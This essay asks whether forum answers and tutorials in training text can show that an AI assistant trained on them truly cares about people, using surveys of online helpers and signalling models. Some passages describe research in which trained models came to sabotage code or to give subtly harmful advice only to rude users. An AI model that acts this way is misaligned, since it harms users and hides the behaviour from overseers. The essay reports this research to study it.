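# Whether cheap help in web text can show that the helper cares

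## What is the argument, and how could forum answers shape an AI's motives?

Large language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting existing text. Much of that text is people helping strangers, in forum answers, tutorials and recipes. Some writers on AI hope that a system that has absorbed so much helping may also have absorbed the concern behind it. According to the cheap-help argument, a reply to that hope, most such help takes very little effort, so people who care about the reader and people who don't write nearly the same thing. On this view, such text cannot show whether an assistant trained on it will care about anyone when caring requires a sacrifice.

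Suppose someone posts on a home-repair forum that their boiler loses pressure every night. An hour later, another user suggests making sure the filling valve is fully shut, then looking for drips at the relief pipe outside. If the pipe drips after the boiler is topped up, the user explains, the expansion vessel has probably lost its charge, and a heating engineer can check it. The user also advises against topping up every day, because fresh water rusts the radiators, and ends with "Hope the house is warm again soon."

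Two people with different motives could have written that answer word for word. Ana once spent a January without heating and doesn't want anyone else to go through that. Ben runs a small heating firm and wants upvotes because the forum lists its most upvoted members on a page that local customers read. He checks the facts as carefully as Ana does because wrong answers lose votes, and he adds the friendly last line because friendly answers gain them. His advice is sound and he has deceived nobody, but if the forum abolished votes, only Ana would keep posting.

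A *sincere helper*, like Ana, helps at least partly because the other person's welfare matters to them for its own sake. A *performed helper*, like Ben, helps only for something else, such as reputation, money, learning or approval, and would stop if that reward went away. Most real helpers have mixed motives. They care about the person, but they also like being useful, like getting votes, or want to put off other work. These definitions count a mixed helper as sincere, even one whose concern for strangers is so faint that ten minutes' inconvenience outweighs it.

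### From predicting text to playing a character

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Help is a recognisable part of that text. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages used for pretraining into 24 formats, including one for tutorials and another that combines discussion forums with comment sections. In *post-training*, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations between a user and an assistant, and by using feedback and reward to make the replies they want more likely and unwanted ones less likely.

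The persona selection model is an account of what post-training does to a pretrained model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) named the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit it to many earlier writers. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They argue that predicting a forum thread well requires some grasp of the people in it, including their goals, tempers and ways of writing. Pretraining therefore leaves a model able to simulate many characters, or "personas". Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly meet this character.

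The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence. Pretraining supplies a spread of hypotheses about the Assistant (is it helpful? rude? manipulative?). An example pairs an input *x* with a reply *y*; training on it raises the hypotheses that predicted *y* and lowers those that predicted the opposite. Read as Bayes's rule, for any character *c*,

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*y* | *x*, *c*).

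The first factor on the right is how probable the character was beforehand, and the second is how likely that character is to give the reply. The practical advice is to ask of any training example, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this view, that post-training only reweights existing hypotheses, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

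Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment with computer code. Researchers trained models to slip security holes into programs that users had requested, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. A person who sabotages someone else's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. When the researchers reworded the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the broader change disappeared, although the code was the same. The effect depended on what writing the code implied about the writer. This supports the hope that training on help will yield a helper's motives. But the boiler answer is weaker evidence of motive than the sabotage, because Ana and Ben both write it, while few well-meaning people would sabotage a stranger's program unasked.

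Marks and colleagues are open about how unsure they are that the character explains everything an assistant does. They lay out a range of views. At one end, the underlying network has aims of its own and merely plays the Assistant, as an actor might. At the other, the network is like an operating system with no aims at all, and whatever aims appear belong to the character it runs. They also doubt that the account will hold indefinitely, because post-training is growing and may teach behaviour that owes nothing to any human character. (A related fear, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is that training produces a tangle of alien drives that happen to earn reward.)

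Even if the character explains a great deal, it may not be one person's. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict what the speaker does. On that definition, Ana and Ben are different personas who happen to behave alike in one situation. But the paper also describes the ordinary assistant as an assembly of fragments from many speakers, which inherits whatever values the fragments contain. An assistant could then be part Ana and part Ben. Some of the speakers are now AIs, too. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that developers now train models on huge quantities of answers from earlier assistants.

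### Can text about helpers reach motives, or only manners?

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests this most directly. One model wrote dialogues in which a human helper assists someone with spreadsheets or gives emotional support during a hard time. A second model then turned the dialogues into short stories by adding narration. In one set of stories, the narration hinted that the helper enjoyed spreadsheets and disliked giving comfort. In a second set it hinted at the reverse, and in a third it hinted at neither. The hints came only through posture, gesture and metaphor. For example, a helper paused with their fingers over the keyboard before answering "Absolutely" and giving correct instructions. The helper never stated the preference, and the help was good in all the stories.

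The researchers then trained an assistant, Kimi-K2.6, on 4,000 stories of one kind and asked it to choose between tasks. It picked the spreadsheet task over the emotional-support task 36% of the time before this training, 43% after neutral stories, 66% after stories whose helpers secretly liked spreadsheets, and 16% after stories whose helpers secretly disliked them. The shift spread to tasks that no story contained, such as logic puzzles. So the attitude behind the help, which was visible only in the narration, changed what the assistant chose. Liking spreadsheets is very different from caring about a person, but the hopeful view relies on the same process, in which an assistant's motives are shaped by the attitude behind the help it reads. The problem for that view is that forum answers have no narrator, so they resemble the stories' dialogue without the narration.

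A second experiment in *Story Imprinting* is closer to the case of Ana and Ben. The helpers in its stories gave good advice until someone insulted them, then gave subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. Only 100 of the 6,000 stories included this switch. After training on the full set, the assistant (GPT-4.1 this time) gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude, compared with 0.9% after training on harmless stories alone. It never did so with users who stayed polite, so they could not have told it apart from a reliably kind assistant.

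Helpful characters also had the most influence. When the researchers gave helpful and dismissive characters different verbal quirks, the assistant picked up the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive one's in about 10%. If ordinary training works the same way, the motives of helpers in the training text matter more than those of bystanders. The effect may be weaker there, though, because the stories were artificial, the training came late and was concentrated, and diluting the stories with ordinary pretraining text made the effect much weaker. The results also don't fit easily with the persona selection model, since third-person stories about humans give no direct evidence of who the Assistant is, and mentioning bees when told not to do something isn't typical of any recognisable kind of person. *Story Imprinting* offers a looser explanation, in which patterns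 carry over wherever the model's internal state in the chat resembles its state in the story.

Text from earlier in training also affects the finished assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents in a small model's pretraining text. When the reflections appeared throughout pretraining, the finished assistant ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. When they appeared only at the end, it ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models trained without reflections. Both studies, though, added text that explicitly describes conduct or values, which the boiler answer does not.

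### The hopeful argument

The hope is roughly as follows. The web is full of people helping strangers, and a model that predicts the web well must be able to simulate them. In post-training, developers train the model to play a helpful character. The model can already simulate a caring helper easily, so developers are likely to get one.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* gives a careful version of the argument, in which predicting human text leaves a model with a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer and how help relates to harm. On this account, post-training selects within that prior rather than creating values from scratch. The essay also predicts that models will cut corners and flatter as people do. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* makes the bolder claim that models learn good and bad from pretraining and that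 further training quickly pushes them towards the good. It cites the pleasant conduct of present assistants as evidence.

The first version of the argument has a weakness. Cosmos Institute traces the prior to text by writers to whom the distinction between help and harm mattered. That distinction mattered to Ben because harmful answers lose votes. A model could learn exactly what helping consists of from a million writers like him and learn nothing about wanting the other person to be well.

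Critics usually question whether playing a caring character amounts to caring. Cosmos Institute itself raises the objection that an actor who can portray a saint is not thereby a saint. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* makes a similar point: developers train a system to predict what a caring character would write, and the imitation may fail outside the conditions of training. The cheap-help argument instead concerns which character the model is playing, so someone who makes it can accept that playing a caring character amounts to caring for every practical purpose.

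### The reply in six premises

No single author seems to have set out the whole reply. Assembled from its parts, it goes like this:

1. An assistant's character comes from the characters that the model learned in pretraining.
2. Most help in text is *cheap*: its cost to the helper is small beside its benefit to the recipient, or private rewards repay it.
3. Where help is cheap, sincere and performed helpers write nearly the same text.
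4. So such text does not settle which kind of helper the model learned, or which kind post-training selected.
5. The two kinds part in *revealing situations*, where helping is costly or against the helper's own interest.
6. Revealing situations are rare in help text but decisive for powerful AI.

If all six hold, then help text gives little reason to expect an assistant to go on helping people, or sparing them, once it could gain by doing otherwise. It does not follow that the assistant is a Ben, because the text doesn't show that concern is absent either. The conclusion also allows for other evidence, from other kinds of text or from tests of the finished system.

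The claim about where an assistant's character comes from is empirical, and experiments on training provide direct evidence about it. The claim that most help in text requires little sacrifice from the helper is also empirical, and depends on how long people spend on their answers and what they get in return.

The claim that helpers who care and helpers who only perform care write nearly alike is partly conceptual. If a performing helper's reward depended exactly on how much good the answer did the reader, that helper would have every reason to write what a caring person would write. Whether votes, wages and thanks track the reader's good that closely is an empirical question. Even if the two kinds of helper do write nearly alike, small differences can add up over many answers by one person.

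The step from similar text to an unsettled character is conceptual. It rests on the principle that an observation equally probable on two hypotheses favours neither. In the formula above, the second factor is then the same for Ana as for Ben, so the odds between them do not change. But those odds may not have been even to begin with. If sincere helpers are more common among the people who write, or easier for a network to represent, a model could lean towards them for reasons unrelated to the content of their answers. So the premise has to be that the text does not *settle* the matter.

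By definition, a performed helper stops helping when the reward stops, so sincere and performed helpers must behave differently in some situations. It doesn't follow that they behave differently when helping takes a lot of time or effort. That claim needs evidence about people, because even a sincere helper like Ana might give up if the boiler took her whole weekend.

The last premise combines two claims. The first is that revealing situations are rare in help text, which one could in principle check by counting. It applies only to help text, since novels, memoirs and news reports describe plenty of people who gave something up to help. The second claim, that such situations will be decisive for powerful AI, is a forecast. It depends on what those systems will be able to gain by not helping, and on whether anyone will be able to stop them.

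## What does it cost to answer a stranger's question online, and why do people do it?

A study of one technical forum in the late 1990s gives figures for both the effort helpers put in and the rewards that may make up for it.

Apache is a free program for running websites, and in early 2000 more than 60% of all websites used it. Its developers gave no official support. They sent people with questions to a newsgroup on Usenet, an older network of public discussion boards, where any user could reply. In *How Open Source software works*, Lakhani and von Hippel (2000; journal version 2003) studied why people replied. From October 1999 to mid-February 2000, they used a computer to monitor the newsgroup and email each person a questionnaire after their first post during that period. Of the 421 people who had posted answers, 122 sent back usable replies, as did 214 of the 1,288 who had posted questions.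 The samples are small, and people who enjoy helping are probably also more willing to fill in a stranger's survey.

Lakhani and von Hippel looked separately at frequent helpers, who had posted at least ten answers since 1996 and more answers than questions. Ten of these 21 people (48%) had spent a minute or less on their latest answer, and only one had spent more than five minutes. The other helpers were slower, but about four in five finished within five minutes.

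Most helpers were quick because they already knew what to say. Those who passed on what they knew took 4.0 minutes on average, while those who looked something up or worked on the problem took 9.3. About two-thirds of the people who knew the answer had once had the same problem, as Ana had with her heating. People learn from having had a problem whether or not it makes them sympathetic.

Askers who got replies estimated that the answers had saved them 381 minutes on average, about 95 times the helper's four minutes. That ratio overstates what each helper saved, because some askers got several replies. The estimate is also imprecise, since nobody can say exactly how long a problem would have taken without help. Among ordinary askers who got answers, 17% said that the replies had solved the problem completely and 39% that they hadn't solved it. But even if the true saving were a tenth of the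 estimate, a helper's four minutes would have saved the asker 38 minutes.

### Should the hours of reading count?

Helpers on Usenet had to read the newsgroup to find questions they could answer. Frequent helpers spent an average of about 80 hours a year on this, and other helpers about 46. Lakhani and von Hippel don't count this time as a cost of helping, because helpers said they read mainly to learn from other people's problems. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), learning scored 5.90 among frequent helpers and 5.75 among the rest. If people would have read the questions anyway, finding one to answer takes no extra time.

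The reasoning is sound for occasional helpers, who were neutral on average about whether they read in order to answer. It is weaker for frequent helpers, who tended to agree that they did (4.95). Frequent helpers had posted an average of 169 answers each over four years. If they read at the same rate throughout those years, they read for nearly two hours per answer. If they read only between their first and last posts, an average of 674 days apart, they read for about 50 minutes per answer.

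Counting every hour of reading can't be right either. The same calculation for occasional helpers gives more than eight hours of reading per answer even on the lower assumption, which is longer than the askers said they had saved. Nobody would spend that long just to help. Only the reading that a helper would stop doing if answering became impossible should count, and the survey did not ask about that. Even if it were the full two hours for a frequent helper, the asker's reported saving would be about three times as long, and the helper would have learned something useful about Apache. Helping would still be a small sacrifice, but largely because the helper learned from the reading, and only partly because it took so little effort.

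### What helpers say about their motives

Of the helpers who answered the question, 96.7% did not know the person they had helped, so friendship explains almost none of the help. The survey asked helpers how much they agreed with each of a list of other reasons, on the same seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral.

| Reason for answering | Frequent helpers | Other helpers |
|---|---|---|
| To promote open-source software | 5.14 | 4.76 |
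| People in this newsgroup have helped me | 4.85 | 5.14 |
| It is fun | 4.81 | 4.38 |
| To improve my reputation in the community | 4.71 | 4.57 |
| To take a break | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| People elsewhere on Usenet have helped me | 4.61 | 5.16 |
| So that others will help me in future | 4.52 | 5.15 |
| The asker might not get a good answer otherwise | 4.52 | 4.08 |
| To improve my career prospects | 3.76 | 3.57 |
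| It is part of my job | 2.23 | 2.52 |

Most of the average ratings are within about a point of neutral, which suggests that helpers had several moderate reasons and no dominant one. The item closest to concern for the asker was about the asker otherwise going without a good answer. Of 122 helpers, 47 agreed with it to some degree, 35 disagreed and 40 were neutral.

The statement is a poor measure of concern for the asker. Lakhani and von Hippel used it to learn whether helpers worried about giving away valuable knowledge. Ben could agree with it wholeheartedly, because a question that nobody else can answer is his best chance to look good. Ana could disagree if she thought someone else would reply, and 61% of the occasional helpers believed that many other readers knew the solution. No item on the list was about whether the helper wanted things to go well for the asker, so the survey cannot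 show what share of helpers were sincere.

Lakhani and von Hippel also distrust some of the reasons helpers gave. Helpers rated reciprocity highly, meaning they wanted to return past help or earn future help. Yet only 21% of the people who posted between 1996 and 1999 had both asked and answered questions. Perhaps helpers felt they were repaying what they had learned by reading, or perhaps they picked the reasons that sounded most respectable.

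Lakhani and von Hippel summarise an earlier survey, in which Constant, Sproull and Kiesler (1996) asked 295 employees of Tandem Computers who had answered colleagues' questions on an internal help line to divide 100 points among eight reasons for doing so. "I enjoy helping others" got 16 points, compared with 17.8 for being a good company citizen and 4.8 for earning respect. But enjoying helping doesn't necessarily mean caring about the colleague, since a person may enjoy it because the other person is better off or because it feels good to be the one who knows.

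### What helpers do when a reward disappears

Behaviour is better evidence of why people help than a questionnaire if one reward disappears while the others stay roughly the same. For people who help partly to impress employers, getting a new job can remove that reward. Xu, Nian and Cabral (2014), in *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, applied this idea to Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. Users with a good record there could post a CV on a sister site, where employers paid to search the CVs and see what each candidate had contributed.

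The test compares answering questions with editing other people's posts. Both are unpaid and take time, but readers vote on answers, and those votes add to the writer's public reputation score. Editing earns no reputation, according to the researchers. If a new job just leaves people with less free time, answering and editing should fall by about the same proportion, but answering should fall further if people had also been doing it to get hired.

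The 2014 draft of *What Makes Geeks Tick?* followed 780 American Stack Overflow users who changed jobs with a gap of no more than a month. The final version, published in 2020, reports that reputation-earning activity fell by 23.7% after a new job, while other activity fell by only 7.4%. The difference of about 16 percentage points looks like the effect of career motives, assuming that a new job doesn't change how much people like answering compared with editing. These users had chosen to post a CV for employers, so the career motive is probably weaker among Stack Overflow users in general.

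Some of these people's help was therefore Ben's kind of help. The averages don't show how it was distributed. Perhaps about one in six people gave up answering once they had the job, in which case the group would contain a minority of performed helpers. Or perhaps nearly everyone answered slightly less, in which case the group would consist of people with mixed motives, some of whom might care about the asker. The help that continued doesn't prove concern either, because puzzles are fun, votes are pleasant and most programmers will look for another job one day. The draft goes too far in describing editing as pure altruism, since plenty of people correct a badly formatted post because it annoys them.

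In October 2005, mainland China blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which removed many of its readers. Contributors outside the mainland could still write for it, but they contributed significantly less after the block, according to Xu and colleagues' summary of Zhang and Zhu (2011). Zhang and Zhu conclude that contributors benefit from having more readers. The result is equally consistent with wanting to help readers and wanting to impress them, because the block left fewer people to help or impress.

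Writers often earn money more directly from tutorials. A recipe site that sells advertising earns more when more people visit. A guide to power drills may contain affiliate links, which pay the writer a commission if the reader buys through them, and a software company may publish free lessons in the hope that readers will want its product. Writers with these incentives have good reason to be clear and correct, because readers are unlikely to return after a recipe fails, but the writer of the drill guide earns the same commission whether or not the reader needed a drill.

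### Where helping costs more

A few people give far more help than the average. In the Apache newsgroup, the 100 most active helpers wrote about half of all the answers. One of them, a member of the group that developed Apache, answered about 2,500 questions in four years, or nearly two a day. At two minutes each, that is more than 80 hours of typing, not counting time spent reading. A reader couldn't tell this from any single answer, because each could have come from someone who posted only once.

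Long service can also bring rewards. Technical workers stand for election as moderators of sites in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. *Estimating Career Benefits from Online Community Leadership* uses the candidates' job histories to test whether being a moderator advances their careers.

Support for people in crisis is a clearer exception. Someone who replies to a suicidal stranger may stay in the conversation for hours and still be upset the next day. Knowing the answer in advance doesn't make this quick, and there is often no solution for other readers to admire. Volunteers may still gain something, such as a sense of purpose or a use for their own past trouble, but this kind of help takes far more effort than writing a note about a server setting.

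Other answers take only a minute to write but can lose the writer a week's income, so time is a poor measure of what an answer costs. Suppose a reader in Ben's town is about to order a new boiler, and Ben, who could install it, writes that the old one just needs a cheap seal. He has given up a sale, but he may recover the income if the reader tells the neighbours how honest he is, so even this isn't a pure sacrifice.

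### How much of the web is help?

*Organize the Web* sorts web pages into 24 formats, including tutorials, and measures how much text each format contributes. It does the sorting with a small classifier trained to imitate a large language model's labels. The pages come from Common Crawl, a public web archive, cleaned down to 200 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Developers usually filter such text further, so the study also reports what two widely used quality filters would select. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, and DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.

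| Share of tokens (%) | Cleaned corpus | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Customer support pages | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Pages of frequently asked questions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |

The first four rows, which consist mostly of help, make up 5.6% of the cleaned corpus and about 9% after either filter. Comment sections and discussion forums also contain a lot of help, but the study does not separate it from the arguments, jokes and gossip. Ana and Ben's home-repair forum could fall under either forum heading. Personal blogs make up another 22.9%, and some of those posts are effectively tutorials. Overall, pages devoted to help make up perhaps a tenth of web text or less, with an unknown amount of help scattered through the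 rest.

The share in a finished training mix can be much higher. When the researchers searched for the blend of formats that would do best on two standard tests, of broad knowledge and common sense, they arrived at 20.3% tutorials and 2.8% question-and-answer forums. Some developers also add such material separately. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that text from Stack Exchange was in the training data for Meta's early LLaMA model and in the Pile, a public training collection, and that OpenAI agreed with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content.

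The categories describe a page's form and purpose, with little information about who paid for it. A recipe from someone's grandmother and one written to carry advertisements both count as tutorials. No category covers crisis support or advice against the writer's own interest. The table therefore shows roughly how much help a model reads, but not how much of it required the helper to give anything up.

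### Fewer people asking since ChatGPT

People wrote most of the archive behind these proportions before AI assistants existed, and they now add to it much more slowly. Stack Overflow users asked 207,169 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), which draws on the site's public database. They asked 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, 4,166 in December 2025, and 969 in September 2026. The true fall is probably steeper, because the database leaves out deleted questions and moderators have had longer to delete old ones.

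AI did not cause all of Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates its start to 2014, when moderators began closing more questions, and faster. Many users have also complained that the site was unfriendly to beginners. But *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found questions fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Han and colleagues point out that Reddit, where people go to talk as much as to solve problems, saw no comparable drop.

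People may still be getting help, but from a different source. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the site's head of community made a similar point in October 2026, saying that predictions of the site's death confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. A programmer who once waited for a stranger's reply now gets one from an AI assistant in seconds. This makes a large difference for training text, because the exchange is private, and if an AI developer does later train on it, the helper in the text is an AI.

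The questions people still post in public are harder. Han and colleagues had an AI model grade 54,600 Stack Overflow questions, mostly about the programming language Python, posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 6.7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The overall number of questions shrank so much that the number of advanced ones must have fallen too, though less sharply. Harder questions probably take longer to answer. In the Apache survey, helpers who had to search for or work out an answer spent more than twice as long as those who already knew it.

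AI may have written some of the newer answers. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release, and many sister sites announced similar rules. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, checked 3.8 million answers on 170 of the sister sites for 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore". By the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted, while no comparable list of ordinary words rose by more than about 7%. On the third of sites where people edited their answers least, the list rose by about 29% relative to ordinary words, but on the most edited third it did not rise. Liu could not observe who had used a model, and people may also pick up an assistant's vocabulary by reading it, so these figures do not measure the share of answers written by AI.

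Newer help text therefore probably contains fewer easy answers from people and more machine-written text. Pasting a chatbot's reply into a forum takes even less effort than Ben's typical answer, and the chatbot wrote the friendly last line, so that line is hardly evidence of how the poster feels about the reader. The remaining human answers may take more effort to write because the questions are harder, but there are few of them compared with the millions that people wrote before 2023, which developers can still use.

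## How much can an act of help reveal about the helper?

A typical Apache helper spent four minutes on an answer, and askers estimated that the answers they received saved them more than six hours. How much would a person have to care about a stranger to make that trade? Let *b* be the benefit to the recipient, *c* the cost to the helper, and *w* the helper's *welfare trade-off ratio*, which is how much the helper values another person's gain relative to an equal gain of their own. A ratio of 0 is indifference and 1 is equal weight. Someone with a negative ratio would rather the other person lost. A person who gets nothing else out of helping will help when

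*w* × *b* > *c*.

Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cooperating to show that you care* that this generalises the biologist W. D. Hamilton's 1963 rule for helping relatives, which uses genetic relatedness in place of *w*.

Dividing by *b* shows that anyone who helped must have had a *w* above *c* ÷ *b*. For the Apache answer, this lower bound is 4 ÷ 381, or about 0.01, so the helper only needs to value an hour of the asker's time more than about 40 seconds of their own. The bound rises to about 0.03 if three helpers shared the saving equally, and to about 0.1 if an answer really saved only a tenth of the estimate, still well below the 1 that would mean equal weight.

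The bound doesn't show how far the helper's ratio exceeds it. Both someone with a ratio of 0.05 and someone who loved the asker like a sister would write the Apache answer. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, explain that any single yes-or-no choice has this limitation. If Alice can have $5 for herself or give Bob $10, her choice shows only whether her ratio towards Bob is above or below 0.5. If her ratio could be anywhere between −2 and 3, finding it to within 0.1 would take 49 such choices.

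Real ratios vary widely. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues asked 30 people to divide hypothetical payments between themselves and ten people they knew, deliberately including adversaries. The average ratio was 0.86 towards the person they felt closest to and −0.86 towards the most distant. A lower bound of 0.01 rules out only the lower part of that range.

How long a helper keeps going can reveal more than the decision to start, because the rule applies to each extra minute as well as to the whole answer. If another minute of checking would save the asker only five more minutes on average, a helper who spends it purely for the asker's sake must have a ratio above 0.2. But Ben, the heating engineer who answers for votes, would also spend that minute if careful answers gained him more votes.

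### How a small reward removes the bound

A person with a ratio of 0 wouldn't spend four minutes helping a stranger without a reward. Every unrewarded answer would therefore come from someone who cared at least slightly, which is enough to make a helper sincere. But when help takes so little effort, a very small reward can be enough to motivate someone who doesn't care.

Call the private reward *p* and measure it, like the cost, in minutes of the helper's time. The helper now acts when *w* × *b* + *p* > *c*, so the bound becomes

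*w* > (*c* − *p*) ÷ *b*.

If answering is as enjoyable as two minutes of free time, the Apache bound halves to about 0.005. At four minutes it reaches zero, and an indifferent person is as willing to answer as to do anything else. At ten minutes it is about −0.016, so even someone who mildly dislikes the asker will help. A little fun, practice or hope of votes is enough to match four minutes of free time.

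A study of everyday helping, *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs* (2025), supports this general form. A weighted sum of the burdens and benefits of helping, including benefits to the helper, predicted who would help across a wide range of situations. People also differed in ways unrelated to the recipient. Those more sensitive to punishment gave the burdens more weight, so two people who care equally about someone may still act differently because one minds the effort more.

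Qi and colleagues' ratio is broader than this argument needs, because it measures a person's overall motivation to raise someone else's welfare, whether that comes from concern, social norms or a wish for a good reputation. On that definition Ana, who answers because she once spent a January without heating, could have the same ratio as Ben. Keeping *p* separate from *w* distinguishes them in the notation, but a reader of their answers still can't see the difference. According to the review *No good deed goes unpunished* (2021), observers have to infer motives from the kind and amount of help, the emotions the helper shows and the circumstances.

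The circumstances of an act of help can sometimes reveal a lot about the helper. *Efficiency Recalibrates Social‐Emotional Trade‐Offs Behind Partner Choice in Direct Reciprocity* (2025) describes an experiment in which two benefactors each spent the same amount of money to shorten a participant's pain, but only one knew that the participant could pay them back. That benefactor may have been expecting a profit, so only the other's help shows that the helper cared at least enough to spend that much.

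### When help earns trust

People who reward helpers often take help as a sign of good character. Among the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert, women who hunt small animals share the cooked meat so evenly that the best hunters give away the largest proportion of their catch. They say they gain friendship and trust in return. A woman who shares generously can expect a friend to watch her children.

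If sharing meat earns a friend's trust, then someone who plans to abuse that trust also has a reason to share. In signalling theory, the study of how hidden qualities become known through behaviour, different types of people *pool* when they all send the same signal and *separate* when each type sends a different one. Ana and Ben pool because they give the same answer about the boiler. In mixed cases, some people of one type behave like the other, so the signal is weak evidence of a person's type.

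Barclay and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when help distinguishes people who value the recipient from people who don't. In the first stage, the helping game, one person can sacrifice *c* to give another a benefit *b*. In the second, the trust game, the recipient decides whether to trust the helper, who can then honor or betray that trust.

Suppose an engineer can answer a reader's question on the home-repair forum, and the reader may later hire the engineer to look at the boiler. An honest engineer repairs it, while a dishonest one sells the reader an unnecessary new boiler. The letters below are the ones used in the model, and the numbers are illustrative.

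| What happens after the answer | Engineer gets | Reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| The reader hires nobody | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0 |
| The engineer does an honest repair | *R* = 1 | *R* = 1 |
| The engineer sells an unneeded boiler | *T* = 1.5 | *S* = −1 |

To solve the model, start with the last decision and work backwards. The engineer counts their own payoff plus *w* times the reader's. An honest repair is therefore worth *R* + *wR* to them and a dishonest sale is worth *T* + *wS*. Honesty is the better choice when

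*w* > (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*R* − *S*).

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, so engineers honor trust only if their ratio is above 0.25. Engineers whose ratio is between 0 and 0.25 care about the reader, but not enough to give up the extra profit.

The reader decides whether to hire the engineer before that. Almost any reader would want to hire an engineer who will be honest. Hiring a dishonest one makes sense only if the reader cares so much about the engineer that the engineer's profit makes up for the reader's loss. Here that takes a ratio above two-thirds, which a parent hiring a son might have. Other readers would like to know whether an engineer will be honest, so they look at which engineers have helped.

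Now go back to the engineer deciding whether to answer the question, knowing that an answer will win the reader's trust. Someone who would repay the trust gains from answering if *w*(*b* + *R* − *P*) + (*R* − *P*) is greater than *c*. For someone who would betray it, the gain is *w*(*b* + *S* − *P*) + (*T* − *P*). Help is a fully honest signal when its cost falls between the two for everyone concerned:

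*w*₁(*b* + *R* − *P*) + (*R* − *P*) > *c* > *w*₂(*b* + *S* − *P*) + (*T* − *P*),

where *w*₁ is the ratio of any engineer who would repay and *w*₂ that of any engineer who would betray. If the answer is worth 2 to the reader, the left side comes to 3*w*₁ + 1 and the right side to *w*₂ + 1.5. Ratios in the model run from −1 to 1, so it is easy to work out who answers at each cost.

| Cost of answering | Who answers | What the answer shows |
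|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Everyone | Nothing |
| 1 | Those with *w* above −0.5 | The engineer isn't bitterly hostile |
| 1.5 | Those with *w* above 0 | The engineer cares a little, but may still cheat |
| 1.75 | Those with *w* above 0.25 | The engineer will be honest |
| 3 | Those with *w* above 0.67 | The engineer cares a great deal |

When helping costs 0.1, even an engineer with a ratio of −1 gains by helping and then cheating. That engineer pays 0.1 and resents the reader's gain of 2, but then makes 1.5 on the boiler and enjoys the reader's loss of 1, for a net gain of 0.4. Indifferent engineers stop helping only when the cost reaches 1.5, the amount they could make by cheating. The earlier rule applies here, with the profit from cheating as the private reward.

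At 1.75, the engineers who answer are exactly those who would be honest, apart from any right at the threshold. At 3, no dishonest engineer answers, but neither does an engineer with a ratio of 0.5. That engineer cares twice as much as honesty requires, but answering would be worth only 2.5 to them. So giving help that takes a lot of effort is strong evidence of concern, but failing to give it is weak evidence of indifference.

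The model also shows why it is risky to judge people by whether they stop helping when a reward disappears. At a cost of 1.75, an engineer with a ratio of 0.5 answers because the reader's trust is worth having. Without that reward, only the benefit to the reader would count, and its value of 1 is less than the cost, so the engineer wouldn't answer despite being a sincere helper. At a cost of 0.1, this engineer would answer even without the reward, while a performed helper wouldn't. Taking away the reward therefore distinguishes the two only when the cost of helping is low.

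### Cheap kindness that nobody expected to matter

The figures for the easiest answer assume that the reader trusts anyone who answers. If readers stopped doing so, engineers would get nothing in return for answering, and at an effort of 0.1 only those with ratios above 0.05 would answer. An answer would then be evidence of at least slight concern. But if readers noticed this and began to trust people who answered, everyone else would have a reason to answer again, and an answer would no longer be good evidence of concern.

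*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2014) calls an action natural if the person did it without foreseeing that it might later impress someone. Even a small, easily copied kindness can be evidence that someone is kind if it was natural, because unkind people had no reason to copy it. In the paper's experiment, participants trusted generous people more when they had been generous before anyone knew that it would matter.

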